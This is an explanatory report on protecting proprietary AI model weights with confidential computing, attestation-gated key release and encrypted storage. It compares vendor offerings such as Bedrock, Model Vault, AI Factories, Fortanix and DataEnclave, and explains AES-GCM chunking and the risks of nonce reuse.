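# Protecting proprietary AI models in the cloud with encryption and confidential computing

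## What has to be protected, and from whom

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a program combines them with a user's input to produce the model's answers, a process known as inference. Companies often run their valuable models on computers that belong to someone else, such as a cloud provider, a hosting firm or the customer, and whoever runs a computer can ordinarily copy what is on it. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent such copying. The processor keeps the model's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's administrators, and the model's owner releases the decryption key only after the hardware has supplied signed evidence of the software it is running.

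### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

The weights hold most of what a developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding such a model would need the same money, as well as the data and research ideas. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of calculations that the weights fit into) and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring and restrictions, so RAND treats theft as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial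 loss.

Once a model has leaked, nobody can take the copy back. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A model's size gives it limited protection against theft. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. RAND expected that moving terabytes of data would be easier to notice than moving a small file. But models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to four bits, so a thief doesn't need to copy the weights at full precision. A trillion weights at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND adds that even a quarter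 of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities if the model is a "mixture of experts", which is built from many parts, only a few of which work on any given input.

Encryption suits weights because they form a single digital object, and because most people who work with a model need only to run its weights, never to read them. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found no comparable object to encrypt in the know-how behind the models. That know-how is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

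### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption at rest protects a file on disk, and encryption in transit protects it on the network. Both are routine, but a model owner can use both and still lose the weights, because neither protects them while the model is running.

During inference, the processor multiplies the user's input by one layer of weights, then passes the result to the next layer, through to the last. It needs the actual values for each multiplication. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption, the best-known of them, was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The server therefore decrypts the weights and keeps them readable in memory for as long as the service is running.

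On a shared server, the model usually runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the host software that creates virtual machines and assigns them memory. An administrator who controls it can save a virtual machine's entire memory to a file. Passwords and disk encryption inside the virtual machine don't prevent this, because the administrator reads the memory from outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes this as an exposure window that access controls and network encryption leave open.

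### Three parties and their fears

Running a proprietary model in the cloud involves three parties. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, holds the rights to its weights. The data owner is the customer whose prompts and documents the model processes. The platform operator runs the physical machines and the host software.

The model owner fears that the operator, or anyone who has broken into the operator's systems, will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the operator might read its documents in memory, and that the model owner's software might keep or leak them. The operator's position gets less attention, but NVIDIA includes it in what it calls a three-way "Trust Dilemma". The operator has to run software it cannot fully inspect, which might carry malicious code or try to gain control of the host. Many operators would also rather be unable to read their customers'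 secrets, because they can then give customers a firmer assurance.

Sometimes one organisation plays two of these roles. A bank that runs a licensed model in its own data centre is both data owner and platform operator, so the model owner has to hide the weights from its own customer, which has physical access to the machine and unlimited time to attack it. This case interests vendors most at present. AI companies have mostly protected their weights by keeping them on systems they control and selling access over the internet, so customers must send them their data. Customers who download an openly published model can keep their data in-house, but the developer has given up protecting the weights. NVIDIA presents confidential computing as the only one of these three arrangements that protects both the weights and the data.

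### The building blocks

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system's kernel. The hardware also disables debugging features inside the TEE, so nobody can pause the program and inspect it.

A *confidential virtual machine* (CVM) is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE. Intel sells the technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. A CVM can run ordinary programs, whereas earlier TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those chips too, and NVIDIA builds a confidential mode into its recent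 GPUs for that purpose.

*Attestation* is signed evidence that a TEE is genuine and has loaded the expected software. As the machine starts up, it computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each component it loads, and the hardware signs these measurements. As NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* points out, altering the kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the measurements.

A *key management service* (KMS) stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. A person or program with permission under the service's policy can use a key without holding it. A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them without releasing them. A KMS often keeps its most important keys in an HSM.

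A *key-release service* connects attestation to key management. It checks the signed evidence against a policy the model owner has set, and releases the key to the weights only if the evidence satisfies that policy. NVIDIA calls this component a key broker. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a company named Fortanix supplies one product that checks the evidence and another that stores and releases the keys.

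### Who is trusted with what

The most detailed public account of how trust is divided among these parts is NVIDIA's blueprint *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, updated in June 2026. Its *Trust & Threat Model* names seven parties, the original three plus four more.

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What the design keeps from it |
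|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Defining the approved software; protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Availability; launching the machine correctly | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | A correct implementation, verifiable measurements, patches | Model keys in production, unless it also runs the key-release service |
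| Application developer | Application behaviour, user permissions, logging | Model keys, readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the release policy; keeping an audit trail | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Sending permitted inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

The model's owner no longer has to place most of the trust in the operator that an ordinary server would require, but much of that trust shifts to the software supplier and the key-release authority. If either of those two fails, the weights are exposed. NVIDIA's table has no row for the chip makers, although all the other protections depend on them. Someone who obtained the private key behind the hardware's signatures could forge attestation for any software.

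NVIDIA claims that the design stops a host administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory and an attacker from copying unencrypted weights off a disk. It should also stop anyone from extracting keys from the places where virtual machines normally store secrets, or from attaching standard debugging tools to the running model. People with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre should not be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". That qualification is important because NVIDIA lists many exclusions.

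Some of the exclusions mainly concern the data owner. The model owner supplies the guest image, which contains the operating system and software that the CVM starts from. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against a malicious image or to stop the application from logging what users type. Attestation establishes that the approved image is running, but not that the image is trustworthy. The data owner therefore has to rely on restricted network connections and agreed logging rules or, where the stakes are high, on a review of the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and want every party to be able to audit the code. They recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program itself and checks that it gets the same result.

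Vulnerable inference code puts every party at risk. The model server processes external text and files inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), the only place where the weights are readable. An attacker who finds a flaw in how the server handles those inputs may be able to run commands inside the TEE, and the hardware will still hide the compromised program from the operator.

A corrupt or careless key administrator is mainly the model owner's problem. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds himself to the key policy, and decrypts the weights without having to break any hardware.

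NVIDIA also excludes side channels (leaks through timing or memory access patterns, for example) and physical attacks on the machine. These two exclusions seem to me the most awkward on the list, because the blueprint is for machines on the customer's premises and the customer is the suspected attacker. Denial of service matters less for secrecy, since the operator can always switch the machine off or refuse to start it, but neither reveals the weights.

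### Where the idea came from

Confidential computing predates the current concern with AI models, but its place in plans to protect them owes much to RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The lowest, SL1, should stop amateurs, while SL5 might plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, though RAND thought it out of reach at the time. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The experts disagreed about much at these upper levels, but RAND reports overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing, while calling the technology "nascent and not production-ready" as of mid-2024.

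RAND set three conditions for the TEE. It must protect against physical attack, which GPU versions then did not. The key to the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's response and nothing else. NVIDIA's 2026 blueprint does not meet the first two conditions, because it excludes physical attack and has the model owner place the key in an outside KMS. It comes closer to meeting the third. Following the blueprint closely gives a model owner real protection against the operator's administrators, but falls short of what RAND asked for at SL4. Even meeting all three conditions would leave many of the 38 attack routes open, including bribed employees and forgotten backups.

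A 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic developed the recommendation into a general design. A member of Pattern Labs had also co-written the RAND report. In the design, a small program called the loader runs inside the TEE, where it fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. This also lets every party inspect it. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It covers only inference, so an attacker could still steal the weights from an unprotected copy left over from training.

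Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described a loader in a separate virtual machine and noted that ways to share encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. This requires much of the trust in the platform operator that NVIDIA's design tries to remove. Anthropic called the work early, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for confidential inference, fairly criticizes the white paper for lacking an implementation anyone could deploy.

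NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and the speech-recognition company Deepgram as doing so with Fortanix.

### From encrypted file to running service

Suppose an AI company licenses a model to a hospital, to run on the hospital's own servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes seven steps that the company and the hospital would follow.

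1. The company encrypts the weights. It also builds and signs the guest image, and places the key in a KMS together with the policy for releasing it.
2. It ships the image and the encrypted weights to the hospital. Anyone who copies the weights on the way gets a file they cannot read, unless they later obtain the key or break the cipher.
3. The hospital's administrators switch on the confidential modes of the processor and GPU and start the CVM from the company's image.
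4. A verifier sends the CVM a fresh random number. The CVM answers with signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the evidence against the policy. If it matches, the key-release service sends the key into the CVM over a secure channel; if an administrator has swapped a driver, the measurements differ and the key stays where it is.
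6. The CVM decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
7. The model begins to answer requests from the hospital's staff. The administrators can still turn the server off, but a copy of its memory now gives them only encrypted data.

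## Choosing where the model runs: the commercial options

The hospital in that example ran the servers itself, and the AI company sent it a file that only approved hardware could open. That is about as far as a secret model can get from its owner. At the other extreme, the model never leaves the owner's systems. Three arrangements are in between: a cloud provider runs the model as one of its services, a developer sets up a separate copy for a single customer, or a vendor installs and runs its own machines in the customer's building. As the model moves closer to the customer's data, more people outside the owner's control get close to the weights.

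Sellers advertise nearly all of these products as private, which can mean two things. *Data secrecy* means that whoever supplies or hosts the model cannot read the customer's prompts. *Weight secrecy* means that whoever runs or houses the machine cannot copy the model. Encrypted memory can provide both, but a seller can offer excellent data secrecy without explaining how it protects the weights, and many announcements switch between the two within a paragraph. A buyer has to work out who is locked out of the protected memory and who wrote the software running inside it.

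### Why customers want frontier models on their own premises

Most of the demand for on-premises models in 2026 has come from companies worried about their own data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes a controversy that began in June, when Anthropic started keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. A consultant whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, warned companies that they risked losing their know-how to the leading AI developers. Microsoft and Palantir also sell AI products to businesses, so they had a commercial interest in the warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they don't train on business customers' data, but some security specialists suspect that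 a developer could still learn a lot from how its customers work.

Some large companies have acted on these worries. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, cites press reports from September that Nvidia, Palantir and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen banned the use of Anthropic's models in its proprietary cybersecurity work.

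Banks, law firms and public bodies often have less choice, because regulations or professional duties require them to keep certain data on their own premises. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claude on-premises* that having to send prompts to someone else's cloud often ended the discussion for them. Daniel Bichuetti, co-head of the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex, similarly says in a testimonial for AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) that Brazilian law firms have strict duties of confidentiality and that many need to keep client data in their own data centres.

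Such customers can already download an open model and run it themselves. Forlini reports growing interest in this approach, called "sovereign AI", but it takes more technical skill and may mean giving up the best performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, called it "trading control for responsibility". Open models also put pressure on the developers of closed ones. The Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) points out that an on-premises version makes Anthropic's Claude available in data centres where a closed model could not otherwise run.

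These accounts are reports and testimonials, several of them from firms with something to sell, and they don't show how many deployments actually exist. In all of them, buyers want their data kept secret. The requirement to keep the weights secret comes from the developers, who set it as a condition for letting the model run outside their own systems.

### The owner's own API

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another over a network. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI sends a prompt to the developer's API and gets an answer, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer holds any keys that protect the weights. Its staff and computing suppliers can access the hardware, and its software handles every prompt in readable form.

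The customer's protection is mostly contractual. Under zero data retention, which OpenAI offers to business customers, the developer agrees not to keep prompts after answering them. Cornelißen quotes the technology site The Register, which called such a pledge "a promise rather than a technical barrier". In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Forlini describes as adding a storage element that customers can hold. These terms limit how long a prompt is kept, but the developer's machines can still read it, and the customer has no direct way to confirm that it was deleted.

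This arrangement is the easiest for the model owner to defend. The owner can watch for misuse, cut off an abusive account and replace a faulty model the same day. Customers need no special hardware and usually get new features first. The main weakness is that it loses every customer whose data must stay on their own premises.

Another company may handle the data for a product that carries a cloud company's name. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service with AWS login and billing that gets new features on the same day as Anthropic's own API. Anthropic contrasts it with Amazon Bedrock, "where AWS is the data processor", meaning the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Both let a customer use Claude through an AWS account, but the contrast implies that prompts sent through the Claude Platform go to Anthropic.

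### A cloud provider's managed service

Bedrock is AWS's service for running other developers' models. The model's owner lets its weights run on machines that AWS operates, and in return reaches AWS's customers. Those customers get the model under their existing AWS contract and access controls. OpenAI (2026) reported in December that after less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster there than any other provider's.

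AWS's main security claim for Bedrock is "zero operator access". In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a post about the software that runs models on Bedrock, AWS says it has removed any technical means for its operators to get at customer data. Encryption in use works differently, by making any copy of the memory an administrator takes unreadable. AWS's approach can protect data just as well in practice, but AWS both builds the restrictions and employs the people they are supposed to keep out, so a customer who distrusts AWS would want someone else to have examined them.

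AWSInsider (2024) reported two of AWS's stated goals for protecting AI data, which included model weights as well as the data customers process. The infrastructure operator should have no access to this data, and customers should be able to isolate it from themselves. The second goal matters to model owners because it would let a company use a model that its own staff could not copy. AWS's more recent *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* describes Bedrock's protection of weights as "industry-leading". This is AWS's opinion of its own product, and model owners negotiating with AWS will presumably ask for something more specific.

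The rules on prompts can change greatly while the hardware stays the same. Customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, on Bedrock at its launch in June 2026 had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, according to AWS.

By September the terms had changed. AWS (2026) said that Anthropic had designated the newer Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", so extra rules on data retention and safety review apply wherever customers buy it. According to IT Brief Australia, AWS may keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may review them for safety.

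Amazon's staff may read some prompts sent to a service that AWS advertises as inaccessible to its operators. This doesn't contradict the advertising, because "zero operator access" covers the machines while they compute an answer, and staff may review only the copies that AWS keeps afterwards. A customer who has read only the security claim could easily miss this. AWS and Anthropic have built an option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers use Covered Models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control.

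### A single-tenant service

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. Cohere added confidential computing to the service on 16 September 2026. Kerner reports that the Encrypted tier combines a confidential virtual machine, on Intel or AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Prompts stay encrypted until they are inside the protected hardware, and answers are sent back encrypted. Model Vault customers pay nothing extra for this.

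Model Vault is mainly meant to keep customers' data secret, and the launch claims were about that data. Manoj Govindassamy, who runs Cohere's inference service, told Kerner that neither Cohere, the cloud provider nor the operator of the machines can see it. Cohere owns the model, so the weights need protection only from other parties. The encrypted memory should also keep the cloud provider from copying the weights while the model runs. Keeping them fully secret would also depend on how Cohere stores them and who can obtain their key.

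Cohere offers more evidence than a contract. Govindassamy said that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies in use. Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, a checking service, so Intel can confirm that the machine has started in the approved configuration. But Cohere supplies the approved software, so the customer still has to trust that this software doesn't secretly log prompts. At launch, Cohere planned to publish the full serving software so that outside auditors could check this, but had not yet done so.

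Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or for every request. If it happens only at the start, a report attached to a later answer could show no problem even though someone had since broken into the running program.

This option suits a company that wants evidence about its supplier but doesn't want to buy and run servers. It doesn't help a bank whose regulator requires the data to stay on the bank's premises, because the prompts still go to a cloud.

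### A vendor-run system in the customer's building

AWS introduced AI Factories in December 2025. The customer provides space, power and cooling, and AWS installs and runs the system, including racks of NVIDIA GPUs or its own Trainium chips, storage and networking. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2 December 2026) announced that customers could use Claude on this equipment, the first time Anthropic's models had been available on customers' premises. AWS's product page lists OpenAI's models on the same terms. The customer's staff reach the models through the usual Bedrock interface, and the computation takes place in the customer's building.

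The customer owns the building that houses an AWS AI Factory, but only AWS personnel may operate the system, according to the AWS FAQ. The customer can negotiate which nationality or security clearance those people need. An organisation can have an AI Factory to itself or share one with a group it trusts, such as several agencies of one government.

Amazon bases its security claims on Nitro, AWS's own hardware and firmware for isolating virtual machines. AWS says that its staff have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines or reading the memory of the virtual machines on them. The latest version, Nitro v7, extends this zero operator access to Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. Amazon also says that model developers cannot see customers' content. Customers can encrypt stored data with keys they manage themselves, including keys held outside AWS.

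All of that concerns data secrecy. On the weights, Amazon says that AWS meets "the security requirements set by Anthropic". Those requirements must be demanding, because the machines are in a building full of the customer's employees. Сизов reports that Amazon considers Nitro v7 one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, which suggests that Nitro protects the weights too. But the keys AWS describes in its public answers are for the customer's data. A model owner considering a similar arrangement would need to ask AWS where the keys to the weights are, and what happens if someone removes a drive or opens a server.

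Cornelißen looked for an independent audit of the zero-operator-access claim and found none. He also found no statement about who owns the weights in an AI Factory, though nothing suggests that a customer may keep them. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) advises buyers to get AWS's privacy promises written into the contract and to ask which AWS staff may enter the building or connect remotely. Both precautions seem sensible, since the published claims come from AWS, which would be at fault if they were wrong.

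According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), customers still manage an AI Factory through a "parent" AWS region, one of the company's ordinary cloud locations, although prompts and answers stay on site unless the customer connects them to other services. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running an AI Factory with no network connection. The suppliers also decide which models a customer may have. In 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 disappeared from Bedrock for a time before AWS announced its return. Because AWS and Anthropic are American companies, a foreign customer also has to consider the CLOUD Act, a US law that can give the authorities access to data an American company controls. How the law would apply to data that AWS says it cannot reach is an open legal question.

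Anthropic's rules on keeping and reviewing prompts apply to Covered Models wherever they are sold, and Amazon offers the Fable models in AI Factories in some places. Buyers who choose to run Fable in an AI Factory for secrecy should therefore ask whether anyone would review the prompts sent there, and who would do it.

AWS quotes a price only after assessing the site with the customer, and expects to need three to six months once the data centre is ready. Early customers are less committed than some reports imply. Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank, Forlex and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras as "looking to" use Claude on their own premises, whereas Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that Akbank already does.

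Google had announced a similar product well before, in April 2025. Its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a managed system for customers' own sites, with a public preview planned for the third quarter (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The system uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which customers can buy from Google or through other channels, and ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. Google also offers an air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, which the US government has authorised for Secret and Top Secret work. For a defence ministry, that is a clear advantage over a system that needs a parent region.

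Google's announcement mentions confidential computing only once, quoting an NVIDIA executive who says that it "enhances privacy and security". It doesn't explain who holds the keys to Gemini's weights, what the hardware attests or whom the encryption is meant to exclude. The government authorisation is evidence that the system protects classified data, but it provides little evidence about whether the customer could copy the model.

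A vendor-run system appeals to a developer because one operator it knows, with staff and procedures it can inspect, is responsible for keeping the weights from every customer. The customer gets a leading model without sending data away or learning to run a GPU cluster, but it depends on the vendor long-term for a system on its own premises.

### Encrypted weights on machines the customer runs

In the last arrangement, the customer or a hosting firm it has chosen runs the machines. There is no trusted operator to protect the model's weights, so keeping them secret depends on the hardware and on whoever controls the key.

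Fortanix, a security company, sells a product for this purpose with NVIDIA. The model owner encrypts the weights, code and settings with a key held in a Fortanix hardware security module, then packs them into an image for a confidential virtual machine. The owner can send the same image to any number of customers, who run it on Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. The key reaches a customer's machine only after the processor and the GPU both pass attestation. Fortanix says the system revokes the key and stops the model if the machine later deviates from the approved state.

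Fortanix addresses its brief to model owners and promises that no administrator, cloud operator or insider can get at the model weights. Prompts stay on the customer's own servers, so the customer can control where they go by restricting the machine's network connections. Kuba Abramczyk, an engineer at the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, says in the brief that the product lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run ElevenLabs models on their own servers. His testimonial shows that a developer with valuable models is willing to rely on the system, but it isn't a test of the protection.

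Fortanix's promise is broader than NVIDIA's description of the underlying technology, so model owners should keep in mind that NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels.

Fortanix offers the security module that holds the key either as an online service or as an on-premises device. If the customer administers a device in its own building, the party most likely to want the weights also controls the rules for releasing them. The model owner would therefore want to remain the administrator, wherever the device is.

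DataEnclave, which the data-storage company VAST Data launched on 22 September 2026, aims to keep both the owner's model and the customer's data secret. Gillin (2026) reports in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* that DataEnclave encrypts the virtual machine's memory, the GPU's memory and the traffic between GPUs, and checks the hardware and software before anything inside can decrypt a model or a document. The model owner and the customer each keep their keys in their own key management systems. For attestation, customers can use a service based on the open-source Trustee project or Fortanix's service. DataEnclave also logs each check and key release, so both sides can later see which programs ran and under what policy.

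A company often adapts a model by training it further on its own data, and the new weights may reveal something about its business. VAST says that the developer's original weights and the customer's adapted ones can work together in the same protected environment while each set stays under its owner's key, so neither party would have to give its weights to the other. None of the other vendors advertises this arrangement.

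DataEnclave runs in customers' data centres, in AI clouds and on air-gapped sites. An air-gapped machine cannot fetch a key from a remote service, so the model owner presumably has to install a key service on the site in advance and trust the policy they set for it. Gillin's account, including the security claims, relies on what VAST says about its own product.

Cohere is one of VAST's first partners, along with the speech company Deepgram and the video-analysis company TwelveLabs. Cohere uses confidential computing in Model Vault to keep itself from seeing its customers' data, and DataEnclave would use the same kind of hardware to keep customers from seeing Cohere's weights.

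### How the products compare

The table describes each product based on its seller's claims. "Unclear" means that a model owner cannot determine the answer from those claims.

| Product | Keys to the weights | Who can touch the hardware | Who can see the prompts | Basis of the protection | Main secret kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own APIs | The developer | The developer and its computing suppliers | The developer | Restricted access and contract | Weights, by never shipping them |
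| Amazon Bedrock | Unclear | AWS | For some models, Amazon's safety reviewers | Access restrictions built by AWS; contract | Data, from the model's developer |
| Cohere Model Vault, Encrypted tier | Presumably Cohere | The cloud provider | Only the customer, according to Cohere | Encryption in use, with attestation; software not yet public at launch | Data, from Cohere and the cloud provider |
| AWS AI Factories | Unclear | AWS staff, in the customer's building | Only the customer, according to AWS; ask about Fable | Access restrictions built by AWS; no independent audit found | Data, from AWS and the developer |
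| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Unclear | Whoever has access to the customer's site | Data stays on site; otherwise unclear | Confidential computing, named without detail | Data, by keeping it on site |
| VAST DataEnclave | The model owner | The customer or its hosting firm | The customer; hidden from administrators, according to VAST | Encryption in use, with attestation | Both |
| Fortanix with NVIDIA | The model owner, through Fortanix's module | The customer or its hosting firm | The customer | Encryption in use, with attestation | Weights, from the customer |

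A buyer that only needs its data to stay on its premises can choose any of the last four options. The choice depends on who should run the machines. A bank with few GPU specialists may prefer AWS's staff to its own and accept being tied to an AWS region. An intelligence agency probably won't, and will look at the air-gapped offers from Google and VAST. If a buyer mainly worries that the developer will look at its data, Model Vault gives it evidence it can check, without any building work.

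For the model owner, the number of sites that hold the model matters as much as how well each one is protected. An API has one operator to watch, but a self-hosted product that sells well puts the encrypted weights in hundreds of buildings, and a successful theft from any one of them is enough to expose the model. Developers therefore have reason to release for self-hosting the models whose theft would hurt them least and to have a trusted operator run the rest. The products on sale roughly fit this pattern. The developers named by Fortanix and VAST mostly make specialised models for speech or video, while Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models reach customers' buildings on systems that a large cloud company manages. SpaceXAI is a notable exception, since NVIDIA lists it as protecting its weights on customers' premises with confidential computing. Business interests may explain part of the pattern,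 because Google and Amazon would both rather sell a whole managed system than the model weights alone.

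## Encrypting the stored weights and managing the keys

A model owner who sends weights to a customer's building first encrypts them so that nobody can use them without a key. The encryption is routine and can run on an ordinary server. Keeping control of the key is harder, and most of the choices that determine whether the weights stay secret concern the key.

### Two keys instead of one

Owners normally use *envelope encryption*. The owner generates a random 256-bit data key, encrypts the weights with it, and then encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that stays in a key management service (KMS) or hardware security module (HSM). Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes the same arrangement for files in Google's cloud, where data keys encrypt chunks of the files and the wrapping keys never leave Google's key service.

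The second key is mostly a convenience. An HSM can wrap a 32-byte data key almost instantly, but encrypting a hundred gigabytes of weights inside it would take far too long. The owner can also wrap the data key again for a new customer without re-encrypting the weights.

Model owners should check whether the key that decrypts their weights leaves the hardware security module (HSM). Fortanix tells them that a "non-exportable" key in its HSM encrypts the weights. But Jaiswal (2026), writing on Fortanix's behalf in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, says the HSM releases the decryption keys to the customer's machine once the machine has passed its checks. These can't be the same key, because a non-exportable key never leaves the HSM. Presumably the non-exportable key encrypts a separate data key, and Fortanix sends the data key to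 the customer's machine. Anyone who obtains that data key can decrypt the weights, however well the HSM protects the non-exportable key.

### Cutting the weights into chunks

A model with 229 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 115 GB. The usual choice for encrypting it is AES-GCM, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, specified in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). AES-GCM is a form of *authenticated encryption*, which hides the data and makes any change to it detectable.

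AES is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time. In GCM, it never processes the weights directly. The program gives AES a 12-byte *nonce*, a number it must use only once with any key, followed by a 4-byte counter. AES scrambles these 16 bytes into a block of "keystream". The program then combines the keystream with 16 bytes of weights using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

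encrypted block *i* = weight block *i* XOR AES(key, nonce followed by counter *i*)

The counter goes up by one for each block. At the end, the program computes a 16-byte *tag* from the encrypted data, and the recipient recomputes it to check that nothing has changed.

A 4-byte counter has 2³² possible values. GCM reserves two of them, which leaves 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes. One operation can therefore cover at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or about 64 GiB (68.7 GB). Beyond that, the counter and the keystream would start to repeat. Smith (2017) reported in *RFC Errata* that an internet specification for AES-GCM had set this limit one byte too high.

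The 115 GB model therefore needs at least two operations, and the same model at 16 bits per weight (458 GB) needs seven. Much smaller chunks work better in practice because each tag covers a whole chunk, so a recipient must hold all of a 60 GB chunk to check it before using any of it. Splitting the 115 GB model into 64 MiB pieces gives 1,707 chunks, which a server can decrypt in parallel to shorten loading. The nonce and tag add 28 bytes to each chunk, or about 48 KB for the whole model.

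### What a repeated nonce gives away

If a program encrypts two chunks with the same key and nonce, both get the same keystream. Suppose the keystream at some position is 1100. A weight of 1011 in the first chunk becomes 0111, and a weight of 0110 in the second becomes 1010. Someone who has only the two encrypted values can XOR them, which cancels the keystream and leaves 1101, the XOR of the two original weights. If that person knows the first weight, XORing it with 1101 gives the second.

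A model owner could easily reuse nonces by accident. For example, a packaging program might number its nonces from zero for every release while keeping the same data key. A customer who stored releases 1.0 and 1.1 could then XOR the two packages and see zeros wherever the weights hadn't changed. Packages also often contain public material, such as a vocabulary file or layers from an open model. If a public chunk shares a nonce with a secret chunk, the customer can recover the secret chunk without the key.

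Repeating a nonce also weakens the tags. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) refers to Antoine Joux's analysis, which showed that an attacker can use repeated nonces to recover the secret value behind the tags and forge valid ones.

The simplest defence is to generate a new data key for each release and use the chunk numbers as nonces. Random nonces also work, but NIST limits them to 2³² encryptions per key, about 4.3 billion, to keep accidental repeats very unlikely. A model with 1,707 chunks stays far below that limit, but a busy wrapping key in a cloud KMS might approach it. AWS avoids the problem by deriving a fresh key from the wrapping key and a 128-bit random number each time a customer encrypts something.

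### What a missing tag allows

Without authentication tags, someone who can't read the weights can still change them. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. In a common 4-bit format, flipping the first bit of 0011 turns a weight of 3 into −5.

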